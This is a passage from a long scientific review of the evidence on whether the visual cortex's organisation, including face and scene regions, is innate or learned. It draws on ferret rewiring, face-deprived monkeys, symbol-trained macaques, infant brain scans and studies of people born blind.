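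Researchers still disagree about whether the columns need activity of any kind to form. In 1999 Justin Crowley and Lawrence Katz removed both eyes from young ferrets and still found that fibres from the thalamus ended in separate patches, which they attributed to chemical labels. But they could not directly check, in animals without eyes, that each patch would have served only one eye, and no one has identified the labels. In 2006 Andrew Huberman, Colenso Speer and Barbara Chapman disrupted the retinal waves of newborn ferrets for about ten days, and normal columns did not form in V1. The waves probably separate the two eyes' fibres in the cortex, and vision then adjusts how much territory each eye keeps.

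### Experience that instructs and experience that permits

Visual experience, like retinal waves, could be instructive, meaning that different experience would produce a different structure, or permissive, meaning that the structure would take the same form whatever the animal saw. The psychologist Gilbert Gottlieb added a third possibility, that experience only maintains a structure already built, as vision maintains the kittens' orientation maps. Depriving an animal of visual experience cannot distinguish these possibilities, because the structure would be missing or damaged in every case. A better test is to replace one kind of experience with another and check whether the structure changes to match.

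In 1970, Colin Blakemore and Grahame Cooper raised kittens in the dark except for about five hours a day, which each kitten spent inside a tall cylinder painted with either vertical or horizontal stripes. From about five months old, the kittens instead spent several hours a week in an ordinary lit room. When the researchers recorded from V1 at about seven and a half months, the neurons responded most strongly to lines tilted close to the direction of the stripes the cat had been raised with. Stryker and Helen Sherk could not reproduce the effect with cylinders in 1975, though an arrangement with goggles did produce it.

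Even a real effect could be permissive, if neurons that preferred the missing tilt had stopped responding. Frank Sengpiel, Petra Stawinski and Tobias Bonhoeffer tested for this in 1999 by imaging the orientation maps of cats raised with stripes. The tilt a cat had seen took up to twice as much area as the tilt at right angles to it. Silent neurons could not account for the difference, so some neurons must have switched their preference to the tilt the cat had seen. But every cat's map included all the tilts, even those it had hardly ever seen. The stripes therefore had an instructive effect on part of the map, while the rest kept a layout that did not come from them.

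Nativists can easily accept that experience permits or maintains brain development. Empiricists need evidence of instruction, in which the content of experience shapes the brain. But this evidence is not enough, because a special-purpose system, such as the one that pairs tastes with sickness, can also learn from the content of experience. The range of content that can shape the same tissue also matters, and the strongest test is to give a piece of cortex signals from a sense it does not normally process.

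### Ferrets whose auditory cortex received signals from the eyes

*Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* describes the surgery. Gerald Schneider found that after he destroyed the surface of the superior colliculus in newborn hamsters, retinal fibres that had lost their usual target grew into other parts of the brain. Douglas Frost, working with hamsters, and Mriganka Sur, working with ferrets, also cut the pathway that carries sound to the auditory thalamus. Retinal fibres grew into the vacated space and formed connections there. The auditory thalamus still sent fibres to the auditory cortex, so that cortex now received signals from the eyes. These operations were done early in development. *Against cortical reorganisation* points out that if a patch of cortex can take on any function, that should be easiest to see in the earliest stages, before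 genes and activity have fully given each area its identity.

In 1990 Anna Roe, Sur and colleagues reported that the primary auditory cortex of the rewired ferrets contained a map of the retina. This cortex normally maps the cochlea, the inner-ear organ that arranges sounds in a single line from low to high pitch. The retina is a surface, so its map needs a second dimension. Part of the new map's order came from the usual layout of the fibres between the auditory thalamus and cortex, and part from the pattern of activity in the retina.

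In 2000, Jitendra Sharma, Alessandra Angelucci and Sur found that neurons in the rewired auditory cortex were about as selective for the tilt of an edge as neurons in V1, and that neurons with similar preferences lay together. But the arrangement of preferred tilts across the surface was less orderly than in V1. The long horizontal connections within the cortex, which link regularly spaced clusters of neurons in V1, were more clustered in the rewired cortex than in normal auditory cortex but less clustered than in V1.

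Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur asked in the same year what the ferrets experienced. They had rewired only the left side of the brain, which handles the right half of the visual field. They trained the ferrets to go to one spout for a reward after a sound and to another after a light, without showing any lights in the right half. Later they presented lights where only the rewired pathway could detect them. The ferrets went to the spout for light, so they treated signals in their auditory cortex as something seen. After the researchers destroyed that cortex, the ferrets could no longer respond to these lights as lights. Using the rewired pathway, the ferrets could also distinguish coarse stripes from a plain field, but they could not see stripes as fine as they could with the normal pathway.

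These experiments replaced one kind of input with another, and the structure changed to match the new input. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur wrote that early activity can "instruct" the architecture of cortex "to a significant extent". If auditory cortex needed only some sort of stimulation, it would have developed its usual organisation, and there is no reason to expect that to include columns of cells that respond to the tilt of edges.

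Laurence and Margolis defend nativism by pointing out that V1 passes signals to many further areas, which work out shape, speed, direction of motion and other features. The rewired ferrets grew no such set of areas in the auditory part of the brain, where the overall wiring was largely unchanged. They also object to drawing conclusions about the whole cortex from one small region devoted to early sensory processing, since higher abilities could still depend on dedicated tissue. Both points are fair. The experiment provides little evidence about faces or number, and Arcaro and Livingstone, who are far from nativists about faces, also emphasise that the rewired cortex handled visual input according to its own inherent layout.

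Their other argument is less helpful to nativism. They quote Sur's remark that the rewired animals show operations that auditory cortex performs anyway, and they add Steven Pinker's suggestion that a change in pitch is rather like a movement in space. On this account, auditory cortex can handle vision because hearing and seeing need similar computations. But a circuit that does the same job for whichever sense it is connected to is close to what an empiricist means by a general-purpose system.

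### Monkeys raised without seeing faces

The ferret experiments reveal little about the later stages of vision, which include the face patches. *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation* (Arcaro, Schade and colleagues, 2017) tested whether these patches need experience of faces. The researchers raised three macaques by hand at Harvard. To keep the infants from seeing faces, everyone who cared for them wore a welder's mask, and a curtain hid the other monkeys in the room, though the three could hear and smell them. They had toys, furry surrogate mothers that moved when they did, and people who played with them several times a day. The researchers judged them lively and curious throughout. After about a year, all three joined groups of other young monkeys without difficulty.

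The deprivation was not quite complete, because testing for face patches requires showing faces. The scans and viewing sessions took at most two hours a week, faces were a small part of them, and the monkeys saw no images with faces until after 90 days. During scans, the monkeys saw pictures in 20-second blocks, each from a single category, and the researchers looked for brain areas that responded more to one category than another. Four monkeys raised normally served as controls.

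By 200 days, normally raised monkeys have four or five face patches, which stay in the same places from one session to the next. The deprived monkeys had weak, variable face-selective responses or none. The researchers correlated each monkey's pattern of responses across sessions, leaving out places that preferred objects. The correlation averaged 0.72 in the controls and 0.02 in the deprived monkeys, which therefore had no stable face pattern. In the deprived monkeys, the region where face patches usually form still responded to faces, but less than to objects or hands.

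The rest of the visual system looked normal. The deprived monkeys had regions for bodies and scenes in roughly the usual places. Their hand regions were, if anything, larger, averaging 311 cubic millimetres against 202 in the controls. The researchers measured retinotopic maps in two of the deprived monkeys. These maps were as similar to the controls' maps as the controls' maps were to each other, even in the cortex where faces are normally represented. These comparisons strengthen the experiment because poor health, a dull environment or a general lack of visual stimulation would have affected more than one category.

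The monkeys' eye movements followed the same pattern. The researchers recorded where the monkeys looked in a large set of pictures. In the 19 pictures that clearly showed both faces and hands, all four controls looked more at the faces, while all three deprived monkeys looked more at the hands. The controls had preferred faces from very early in life, months before a scanner could detect their face patches. Arcaro and colleagues propose that looking at faces causes the face patches to form. In their account, when a monkey looks straight at faces, it repeatedly activates the cortex that represents the centre of gaze. Connections there adapt to this input, and a face patch forms in a predictable position without any inborn representation of faces.

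The study had only three deprived monkeys, too few to estimate how much individuals vary, but the differences were large and appeared in every animal. It is harder to tell whether seeing faces builds the patches or keeps them from disappearing. Arcaro and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities when they write that experience is necessary for "formation, or maintenance". A nativist can say that an inborn face system deteriorated for lack of use, as the kittens' orientation maps did. Arcaro and colleagues answer that no one has found face patches at birth or a gene that marks them, and that an inborn category bias weak enough to fit their results is "essentially unfalsifiable". That claim is too strong, because patches that deteriorate must exist beforehand, and scans of newborns can look for them.

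The monkey experiments also leave open whether seeing faces shapes the face patches or only triggers a prepared programme. The patches need exposure to faces in particular, which rules out the simplest permissive account, in which any visual activity would be enough. But a strongly nativist account could also include a prepared circuit that matures only after the monkey sees faces, and this would produce the same scans in monkeys that had never seen one.

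### Do behaviour and cortex conflict?

Nine years earlier, a similar experiment had seemed to support nativism. Yoichi Sugita raised ten Japanese macaques for 6, 12 or 24 months with carers who wore masks, then showed them photographs before they had seen a real face. He reported that they preferred human and monkey faces to objects and could tell apart individual faces of either species. He then let each monkey see the faces of only one species for a month. The monkeys soon became good at telling apart faces of that species and struggled with those of the other. Sugita concluded that monkeys can process faces without prior experience of them, and that experience then narrows this ability.

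Many researchers accepted this. McKone, Crookes and Kanwisher (2008) cited work on monkeys reared without faces among the findings that had overturned the view that face recognition develops mainly through experience. Sgadò, Pross and colleagues (2024), in *Face processing in animal models*, still read Sugita's work as evidence of an innate response to faces, alongside newborn chicks' preference for face-like patterns and later work on three-week-old rhesus macaques raised without faces.

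Arcaro and colleagues re-examined Sugita's statistics. On average, the deprived monkeys looked more at faces than at objects, but the difference was significant only in normally raised monkeys. The same was true of telling faces apart. This weakens Sugita's claim without supporting the opposite one, since a small group of animals can easily fail to show a significant difference even when a real preference exists. The two studies also used different tests. Sugita offered a choice between a face and an object, while the key pictures in the Harvard study showed faces and hands together to monkeys for whom hands had been the most interesting things to look at. A mild inborn preference for faces could appear in the first test but be outweighed by interest in hands in the second.

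Even if Sugita's monkeys did prefer faces, that would be consistent with the Harvard scans, because a preference for looking at faces need not come from a face patch, and he did not scan his animals. John Morton and Mark Johnson proposed in 1991 that newborns have a crude mechanism that turns their eyes towards anything laid out roughly like a face, and that the cortex learns the details from what the infant then looks at. The mechanism would lie mainly below the cortex, in places such as the superior colliculus, where, as Sgadò and colleagues note, some neurons in monkeys respond faster and more strongly to face-like patterns than to others. Livingstone (2018), from the Harvard laboratory, agrees that a mechanism below the cortex drives early looking, but rejects the idea that it contains a template of a face.

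The ability to tell individual faces apart is harder to explain by such a crude mechanism, but it may not require a special mechanism. A visual system trained on other objects could have what it needs to distinguish faces. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that an artificial network did, even after they removed the faces from its training images, in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network Selectively Deprived*.

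In *The role of early visual experience on facial expression and identity tuning*, Sharma and Livingstone (2025) examined both looking behavior and cortical responses in three of the Harvard monkeys, which had been seeing faces for two, three and five years respectively. The two with less experience still preferred to look at hands, while the one with five years had lost that bias. Yet in all three, neurons in the temporal cortex responded to a mixture of faces and hands, and the researchers could not tell from these responses which monkey a picture showed or whether its expression was threatening. They could tell both from the responses of normally raised monkeys. In another report, Sharma and colleagues take a more positive view, because the deprived monkeys acquired some face selectivity and came to look at faces, but they describe the same lasting deficits.

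A monkey can come to look at faces much as other monkeys do while its cortex still represents faces abnormally. The main question left between nativists and empiricists is whether the crude early mechanism is tuned to faces or responds to any pattern with more detail at the top than at the bottom.

### Symbols learned early

Monkeys did not evolve to recognise letters, so if they are trained on letters, the content of any brain region that results must come from experience. Such training tests the later stages of vision as the striped cylinders tested V1. In *Novel domain formation reveals proto-architecture in inferotemporal cortex*, Srihasam, Vincent and Livingstone (2014) trained seven male macaques, aged one to five, on three sets of 26 shapes. The sets were Helvetica digits and letters, blocky figures like Tetris pieces, and simple cartoon faces that differed in one feature at a time.

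The monkeys learned sets of shapes on a touchscreen in their home cages. Each shape in a set stood for a number of drops of liquid, from 0 to 25. Two shapes appeared, and the monkey received the number of drops for whichever it touched first. There was no wrong answer, but a monkey that knew the values could choose the larger reward. Learning a set took six to eight months, and the monkeys reached about the same accuracy on all three sets.

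Before training, no part of the cortex distinguished any set from its comparison pictures. The comparison pictures for the letters and blocks were similar shapes the monkeys had not been trained on, and those for the cartoon faces were real monkey faces. After training, every monkey had patches in the temporal lobe that responded more to the set it had learned. The patches lay in a consistent order, with the one for cartoon faces nearest to the natural face patches, the one for letters below it, and the one for blocks usually lowest. This order was the same whether a monkey had learned the letters or the blocks first.

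Experience determined what these regions respond to, because the monkeys could not have had an innate programme for Tetris shapes that only needed triggering. Something else must have determined where the regions formed. The monkeys used all three sets for the same purpose and were equally good at them, so Srihasam and colleagues could rule out differences in use or skill. An existing division of the cortex by category also fitted the results poorly, because after training the natural face patches responded less to cartoon faces than to real ones, and a separate patch beside them had come to respond to the cartoons.

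Curvature fits the locations of the three patches better than position in the visual field does. Along the stretch of cortex where the patches lie, the preference shifts from curves to straight lines. Every cartoon face has several curves, the letters have a mixture of curves and straight lines, and the blocks have no curves. The patches also lined up with the retinotopic map, running from cortex that represents the centre of gaze to cortex that represents the edge of vision. But the shapes were all about the same size, and the monkeys moved around freely while they learned them, so it is hard to see why the shapes would have appeared at such consistently different positions in the visual field.

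In *Behavioral and anatomical consequences of early versus late symbol training in macaques*, Srihasam, Mandeville and colleagues (2012) found that intensive training produced symbol regions in young monkeys but not in adults, who also processed the symbols less fluently. Arcaro and colleagues combine the results of symbol training and face deprivation to conclude that experience is both necessary and sufficient for such regions to form. "Sufficient" is too strong, because the process also requires a young brain and a cortex that already has a rough layout.

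The symbol regions make it more plausible that face patches are learned. If months of practice can produce a region for Tetris blocks, experience could presumably produce one for faces. This does not prove that face patches are learned, because faces could still get special help that letters do not. The explanation for where the regions form is less certain than the finding that they form, because it depends on three sets of shapes that differ in more than curvature. No one has yet trained monkeys on sets that differ only in curvature.

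## Brain scans of newborns and infants

Scans of very young monkeys can test whether face patches exist before the animals have seen many faces. Scans of human infants allow a similar test. No one could raise a child without letting it see faces, but researchers can record the age at which each part of the adult layout appears and estimate how much the child has seen by then.

### How researchers scan infants

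Functional MRI requires a person to lie still inside a noisy machine, so researchers usually scan newborns while they sleep. Because a sleeping baby can't look at pictures, the researchers record the slow fluctuations in activity that occur in any resting brain. Regions whose activity rises and falls together are probably connected, either directly or through other regions. This correlation, called functional connectivity, gives evidence of how the brain is wired but not of what any region responds to.

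Researchers need the infant awake to find out what a brain region responds to. *Cortical Face-Selective Responses Emerge Early in Human Infancy* (Kosakowski, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure used at MIT. Researchers swaddle the infant, protect its hearing, play lullabies, and place its head in an infant-sized receiver coil. An adult goes into the scanner too, and the infant watches films in a mirror for as long as it stays awake and content.

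Head movement then spoils much of the data. Each measurement covers a cube of brain two or three millimetres wide, so even a small movement mixes signals from different pieces of cortex. Kosakowski and colleagues collected about 35 minutes of data per session and could use about 17 minutes of it. Kamps, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The cortical scene processing network emerges in infancy*, saw 64 infants over 102 visits and got enough usable data from 17 of them.

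Samples this small can easily miss real differences, so failing to detect a response is weak evidence that it is absent. The locations of responses are also approximate, because few infants stay still long enough for a detailed anatomical image. Kosakowski and colleagues spent two to eight hours aligning each infant's scan with the others, partly by hand.

### Maps and face patches in infant monkeys

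Monkeys are easier to study because researchers can steady the head with a padded helmet and scan the same animal for years. In *A hierarchical, retinotopic proto-organization of the primate visual system at birth*, Arcaro and Livingstone (2017) scanned two macaques at 10 and 18 days old. Films produced almost no measurable response in the cortex, but the resting activity was already organised. When the monkeys were more than 18 months old, the researchers mapped their visual areas and laid the boundaries of 16 areas over the newborn scans. Each area's activity correlated most strongly with that of the same area in the opposite hemisphere, less with that area's neighbours, and least with areas further away. The fMRI signal spreads slightly into adjacent cortex, which can make neighbours look connected, but this spread does not explain the correlation between hemispheres. The areas also fell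 into groups that matched the dorsal and ventral streams.

To look for retinotopic maps, the researchers divided V1 into eight bands, from the centre of gaze out to 10 degrees. They matched each point in the rest of the visual cortex to the band it correlated with best. The resulting map differed from the one they measured later by only 2.2 degrees on average. It extended into the cortex where face patches would form, and the site of one future patch correlated best with the band at the centre of gaze. Arcaro and Livingstone call this early layout a proto-organisation, a coarse arrangement on which later specialisation builds.

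The study had only two monkeys, and both had been able to see for at least ten days. But ten days of a newborn's unsteady gaze seem unlikely to have produced maps across the whole visual system, and Arcaro and Livingstone note in their later review that the maps persist in monkeys prevented from seeing shapes. The evidence that a preference for curves comes before face patches is weaker, because the researchers tested for that preference in one monkey at 186 days, about when face patches first appear.

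In *Development of the macaque face-patch system*, Livingstone, Vincent and colleagues (2017) tracked face patches in four macaques that lived with their mothers and saw plenty of faces. They compared responses to photographs of monkey faces and of straight-edged objects. The adult pattern of patches was clear by 153 days in one monkey and by 199, 207 and 277 days in the others, and at most faint at earlier ages. In the two monkeys scanned most often, the cortex that would become face patches responded strongly to faces at around three months, but just as strongly to objects. It became selective for faces mainly because its response to objects declined.

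Monkeys under two months old would not look at photographs, so the researchers showed them films. At about one month, the regions where face patches would later form responded more to films of monkeys grooming each other than to films of scenery. Pixelating the faces in the grooming films did not significantly reduce the response, so the stronger response to grooming is not clear evidence of an early response to faces. In older monkeys, visible faces produced a clearly larger response than pixelated ones.

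Livingstone and colleagues also examined the amygdala and the pulvinar, two structures below the cortex that some researchers think help the cortex learn about faces. Neither responded more to faces than to other things at any age. This counts against one version of the proposal that a crude mechanism below the cortex guides early looking. It is weaker evidence against versions that rely on the superior colliculus, and the scans may have missed responses in the amygdala.

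Electrodes detect some kinds of organisation earlier than scanners do. Hillary Rodman and colleagues found face-selective neurons in monkeys about five and a half weeks old. Other researchers have found V1 neurons selective for tilt at one week, although V1 barely responds in fMRI before four weeks. A face patch contains hundreds of thousands of neurons, so a few selective ones would not show up in a scan. A structure may therefore have formed before the age at which fMRI first detects it.

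### Newborn humans

*Functional organization of the human visual system at birth* (2025) analysed resting scans of 584 newborns, some taken within hours of birth, from the Developing Human Connectome Project, a large European study. The visual cortex already had three pathways, one ventral, one dorsal and one along the side of the brain. Each had an orderly progression from back to front and an adult-like topographic layout. The pathways were more distinct in babies born later in the third trimester. Dorsal areas were close to the adult pattern even in the least mature babies, while ventral areas, which include the future face and scene regions, were still immature.

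Babies scanned within hours of birth have had almost no chance to learn from sight, so their scans are the best human evidence for a proto-organisation. The researchers argue that the third pathway, which they did not expect from studies of macaques, also points to intrinsic development. But retinal waves could have refined the maps for months before birth, and the scans provide no evidence about responses to faces or any other category.

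In 2020 Frederik Kamps, Daniel Dilks and colleagues examined resting activity at the sites of future face and scene regions in babies who were about four weeks old on average. Activity at the two face sites was more correlated with each other than with activity at the scene sites, and the scene sites were also more correlated with each other. The face sites had stronger links to the part of V1 that represents the centre of gaze, and the scene sites to the part that represents the edge of vision. The researchers concluded that these connections exist before the regions take on their functions and may guide how those functions develop.

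Emily Kubota, Kalanit Grill-Spector and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2025 by studying white matter, the bundles of fibres beneath the cortex. They scanned infants from birth to six months, as well as adults, using diffusion MRI, which traces fibres by measuring how water moves along them. From birth, the connections of the ventral temporal cortex differed according to the type of cortex, the category each site would later prefer, and distance from the centre of gaze. Some connections strengthened over the following months and others weakened, so the researchers argue for both an innate layout and later change.

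In both studies, the researchers used adult brains to locate the face and scene sites in the cortex. The results show that these sites have different connections early in life, but not that either site responds to faces or scenes yet. A strong link to the centre of gaze would help with anything a person looks at directly, including letters, so it fits well with a general-purpose system.

Neuroscience News' *Born to Connect* reports that a Yale group used scans from the Developing Human Connectome Project to study the "social perception pathway", and found that newborns' brains are already wired for social awareness. Katarzyna Chawarska, one of the senior researchers, points out that newborns already prefer faces and gaze. The finding would favour nativism more if the pathway carried only social information. Resting activity can show that the regions are connected, but not whether the connection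 also carries other information.

### Two-month-olds and pictures of everyday things

The largest study of awake infants, from Trinity College Dublin, is *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex* (O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers scanned 130 infants at about two months and half of them again at about nine months. After removing scans with too much movement, they had data from 101 infants at the younger age and 44 at the older, which they compared with data from 17 adults. The infants saw three pictures from each of 12 categories, including cats, trees, food and shopping carts. The researchers left out faces because other studies had covered them.

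The researchers analysed patterns of activity within a region rather than its overall response. For each pair of pictures i and j, they calculated a similarity Sᵢⱼ by correlating one infant's pattern of activity for i with another infant's pattern for j. They averaged these similarities over all pairs of infants to produce a 36 × 36 table. If a region represents categories, its patterns for two different cats should be more alike than those for a cat and a tree. The researchers could also correlate the infants' table with the adults' table for the same region.

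| Region | Correlation with adults at 2 months | Correlation with adults at 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| Early visual cortex (V1 and nearby areas) | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Ventral visual cortex | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Lateral occipital cortex | 0.12 | 0.30 |

In two-month-olds, responses in the ventral cortex grouped pictures by category and separated animate from inanimate things. This held after the researchers controlled for the pictures' size, elongation, colour and compactness. The correlation between the responses and a simple animate-or-inanimate scheme was 0.20 at two months, 0.55 at nine months and 0.66 in adults. At every age, the rubber ducks were grouped with the animals, so "animate" here must mean something about how things look.

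The similarities were tiny, ranging from about −0.008 to 0.008 in the ventral cortex at two months, so the result depends on averaging over many infants. An infant's table at two months was no closer to that infant's own table at nine months than to another infant's. O'Doherty and colleagues also did not control for curvature or texture, which tend to differ between animals and objects such as shelves and fences. The scans are therefore stronger evidence that the cortex carries information about categories early on than that it represents the categories as such.

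The lateral occipital cortex, which responds to the shapes of objects in adults, had no reliable pattern at two months. The signal there was about as good as in early visual cortex, so the researchers think the region did not yet distinguish the pictures. In The Transmitter's *Infant visual system categorizes common objects by 2 months of age*, O'Doherty raises another possibility, that the region's structure varies between infants and averaging hides it.

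This late development may explain why studies using electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages on the scalp, had suggested a slower start. *Visual category representations in the infant brain* (Xie, Hoehl and colleagues, 2022) found that infants' responses to categories reflected simpler visual features than adults' responses did. *The emergence of visual category representations in infants' brains* found responses to faces only after four months. EEG cannot separate neighbouring regions well, and O'Doherty and colleagues suggest that the lateral cortex may account for much of the change it detects.

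O'Doherty and colleagues then compared the infants with AlexNet, an artificial neural network for recognising objects in photographs. They used one version with random weights, one trained on labelled photographs, and one trained by self-supervised learning. They showed each network the same 36 pictures, made a table of similarities from the activity in each layer, and correlated it with the infants' table. The trained networks matched the infants better than the untrained one did, and the infants' ventral cortex was most similar to the deep layers. Some layers of the self-supervised network matched the infants' ventral cortex better than they matched the adults'.

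The comparison with the untrained network shows that infants' cortex has features this architecture does not produce with random weights. The trained networks show that such features can be learned from images, but not that infants learned them. The networks also trained on a huge number of sharp photographs, whereas a two-month-old has blurred vision and has seen far less variety. O'Doherty and colleagues leave open whether two months of sight produced the infants' categories or a biological mechanism supplied them from birth. They doubt that experience is the whole explanation and suggest that infants have some innate responsiveness to categories, which learning then adjusts.

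### Faces, bodies and scenes from two to nine months

The first search for category-selective regions in infants had a negative result. Deen, Richardson and colleagues (2017), in *Organization of high-level visual cortex in human infants*, scanned 17 infants and got usable data from nine, aged three to eight months. Eight of the nine had regions that responded more to films of faces than to films of scenes, or the reverse, in much the same places as in adults. But in the six infants who also saw films of objects, no region responded more to faces or scenes than to objects. The same scans showed strong responses to objects, so poor data could not easily explain the result. Deen and colleagues concluded that the broad layout appears within months of birth, and that highly selective regions develop later and may need more visual experience.

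Five years later, Kosakowski, Cohen and colleagues (2022), from the same laboratory, scanned infants aged two to nine months with a better scanner coil. They found that a region in the position of the adult fusiform face area responded more to faces than to bodies, objects or scenes. Another region was selective for scenes and a third for bodies. In four other regions that are selective in adults, the infants' selectivity was not statistically significant.

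In 2024, Kosakowski and colleagues combined these data with older scans to see whether selectivity increases with age. The analysis used 37 sessions from 33 infants. In each infant, they used part of the data to find the 5% of measurement points in a large search area that responded most to faces, then measured those points' responses in the rest of the data. This prevents chance fluctuations from counting as selectivity. Even in the younger half, aged roughly two to five months, the fusiform region and a region in the superior temporal sulcus, a groove on the side of the brain, responded more to faces than to each of the other categories. A region in the medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, gave a similar result, though its advantage for faces over objects was not quite significant in the younger group. The researchers conclude that face selectivity starts within a few months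 of birth and needs little visual experience.

Kamps and colleagues did the same for scenes in 2026. They compared films of scenes with films of objects, faces and scrambled scenes, and pooled data from their 17 infants with data from 15 in the 2022 study. On average, all three regions that respond to scenes in adults responded more strongly to scenes than to the control films, including in infants who could not yet crawl. These regions can therefore form before infants navigate on their own.

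Kamps and colleagues also estimated how long such infants had spent moving or being carried, by texting 222 parents at random times of day to ask whether their baby had just been doing either. By about three and a half months, close to the average age of the younger half of the sample, an infant had spent an estimated 286 waking hours in motion, 147 of them facing forwards. They accept that passive viewing could have produced scene regions within that time, but they think their results are equally consistent with little or no need for visual experience.

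### Are early face responses about faces?

Arcaro and Livingstone argue in their 2024 review that early responses to films of faces may come from simpler properties of the films. Faces are round and tend to be at the centre of gaze, and they move in a different part of the visual field from the movement in films of scenery. Cortex that represents the centre of gaze and responds strongly to curves would therefore respond more to faces than to scenery, even if it did not distinguish faces from other round objects at the centre of gaze. The pixelated films show that this can happen in monkeys. Arcaro and Livingstone apply the same reasoning to Deen's infants, whose face regions were defined by comparing responses to faces and scenes.

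Deen and colleagues had already tested some of these explanations. Shrinking the scene films to 80% of the size of the face films did not change the preferences. For scene regions, the film's category predicted responses better than its fine detail or number of right angles did. For face regions, category and simple features predicted much the same responses, so the researchers could not separate their effects. They recommended adding a control film with little fine detail and many curves.

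The infant researchers mainly reply that the later studies compared faces with several other categories. In 2022, Kosakowski and colleagues found that visual "protomaps", their term for an early layout based on simple features, did not explain the selective responses. In 2024, they also used their method to select points in early visual cortex. If the face films had merely been brighter or busier than the others, these points should have seemed selective for faces too. They responded more to faces than to objects, but not significantly more than to bodies or scenes.

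The reply is stronger for scenes. Kamps and colleagues measured fine detail, right angles and motion in every film, including motion near the edges, and none of these accounted for the scene regions' preference. But early visual cortex also preferred the scene films, and when the researchers removed its signal from the analysis, the scene regions' preference weakened. It remained significant in the pooled sample but not in the new sample alone.

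The reply is incomplete for faces, because a region further along the ventral stream could respond to a combination of simple features, such as a round outline with more detail at the top, that has no comparable effect on early visual cortex. The 2024 study included no scrambled or pixelated faces to test this. Its best evidence against a purely visual explanation is the response in the medial prefrontal cortex, which a preference for curves near the centre of gaze is unlikely to cause.

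The human and monkey results also conflict in their timing. Monkeys mature much faster than humans, and Kosakowski and colleagues treat the age at which macaques develop face patches as equivalent to about three years in a child. But Kosakowski and colleagues found face selectivity in human infants under five months. The two species may develop it at different stages, or moving faces may reveal a preference that photographs do not. Showing human infants films with pixelated faces would help decide between these explanations.

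### What timing can show about origins

A structure present in early infancy could still be learned. The two-month-olds in Dublin had already had about two months of sight, and activity had shaped their visual system before birth. Learning can also be fast. In kittens, closing one eye for three or four days markedly changes V1. It is safer to infer that a structure is innate when newborns are scanned within hours of birth, but those scans show maps and pathways, which empiricists already accept.

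A structure that appears late isn't necessarily learned, either. Adult teeth appear years after birth without any learning. The lateral occipital cortex may develop late because infants have to practise reaching for objects first, which would be learning, or because its fibres acquire their insulating sheath later than those of ventral regions, which could happen on a fixed schedule. O'Doherty and colleagues mention both possibilities, and their scans cannot distinguish them. The immature ventral areas of newborns could also need experience to develop, or simply time to grow. Face patches take roughly 200 days to appear in monkeys, and this delay would be equally ambiguous on its own, but studying monkeys raised without seeing faces showed that experience is necessary.

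Poor measurements can also make a structure seem to develop later than it does. Given the evidence in 2017, an empiricist could reasonably have argued that infants lack selective regions because they have not seen enough. The later scans found such regions in infants, so that argument no longer holds, but they did not show that the regions are innate.

Comparing premature and full-term babies is one way to separate the effects of maturation and experience. A baby born two months early has had about two months more visual experience than a full-term baby conceived on the same day. If a brain region develops according to time since conception, it should be equally developed in both babies. If it depends on visual experience, it should be more developed in the premature baby. Premature birth can also affect the brain in other ways, which could confound the comparison. O'Doherty and colleagues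 had 29 premature infants in their sample of 130 and plan to compare them with the full-term infants.

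## Blind people, early brain injury, twins and readers

Premature birth, blindness, early brain injury, twin births and learning to read are natural experiments, events that change a person's experience or brain without a researcher assigning them. They let researchers study deprivation and damage that no one could ethically inflict on a child. But people who differ in one respect usually differ in others, and some of the best-known cases involve a single patient.

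### The argument from neural wiring

Empiricists often cite the brain's plasticity, its capacity to change with experience or injury, as evidence that any piece of cortex can take on any job. Laurence and Margolis think the limits on plasticity support nativism. Their argument is an inference to the best explanation: it accepts a hypothesis because it would explain the evidence better than its rivals, and new evidence can overturn it. The steps are:

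1. The Munc18-1 mice formed the brain's layers and main pathways without synaptic transmission, so experience does not lay out the basic structure.
2. In people born blind, many parts of the visual cortex do their usual job using hearing or touch, so visual input cannot be what gave them that job.
3. Some people injured early in life never recover one particular ability, despite having healthy cortex elsewhere and years of relevant experience.
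4. Some genetic conditions also impair one ability and spare others, and experience does not repair the deficit.
5. The brain's plasticity is therefore tightly constrained.
6. The best explanation of these constraints is that the brain starts with many systems specialised for particular kinds of information.

Laurence and Margolis later made this one of seven arguments for nativism in their 2024 book.

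An empiricist can accept that plasticity has limits but explain them differently. If inborn maps and connections fix only where a function develops, as Arcaro and Livingstone hold, a region could appear in the same place in everyone, including blind people, without being innately specialised for its content. The human cases are more informative than the mouse results, which fit both explanations because both sides accept that layers and pathways are innate.

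### Faces that blind people hear and touch

If the face region forms because people look at faces, people who have never seen anything should not have one. Job van den Hurk and colleagues tested this in *Development of visual category selectivity in ventral visual cortex* (2017). They scanned 14 people born blind while they listened to sounds related to faces (such as laughing and chewing), bodies, scenes and objects. Twenty sighted people both heard and saw examples from the same categories. The researchers could use the blind participants' patterns of activity in the ventral temporal cortex, which includes the face and place regions, to predict which category a sighted person was looking at. The finding also held for participants born without eyes, who presumably never had retinal waves.

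The primary visual and auditory cortices also responded differently to the four kinds of sound, but their response patterns did not generalize from hearing to sight. The layout that blind and sighted people share is therefore in the later stages of the visual system.

N. Apurva Ratan Murty, Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues used touch instead. Participants lay in the scanner and handled 3D-printed faces, hands, chairs and mazes on a rotating ring (MIT News, *Face-specific brain area responds to faces even in people born blind*). Fifteen were sighted and 15 had been blind from birth (Discover, *Face Selectivity in the Blind Brain*). In both groups, the site of the fusiform face area responded more to the faces than to the other objects, and to a similar degree. Kanwisher attributes the sighted group's response to visual imagery, but people born blind have no visual memories.

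The researchers also looked for what determines the region's location. The blind participants had never had input from the fovea, the centre of the retina, so looking straight at faces could not have put the region there. Their face region also responded no more to spheres and eggs than to cubes, which is evidence against a preference for curves as the explanation. Functional connectivity was a better predictor. A model trained on sighted people to locate the face response from each site's functional connectivity with the rest of the brain also worked for blind people, and vice versa.

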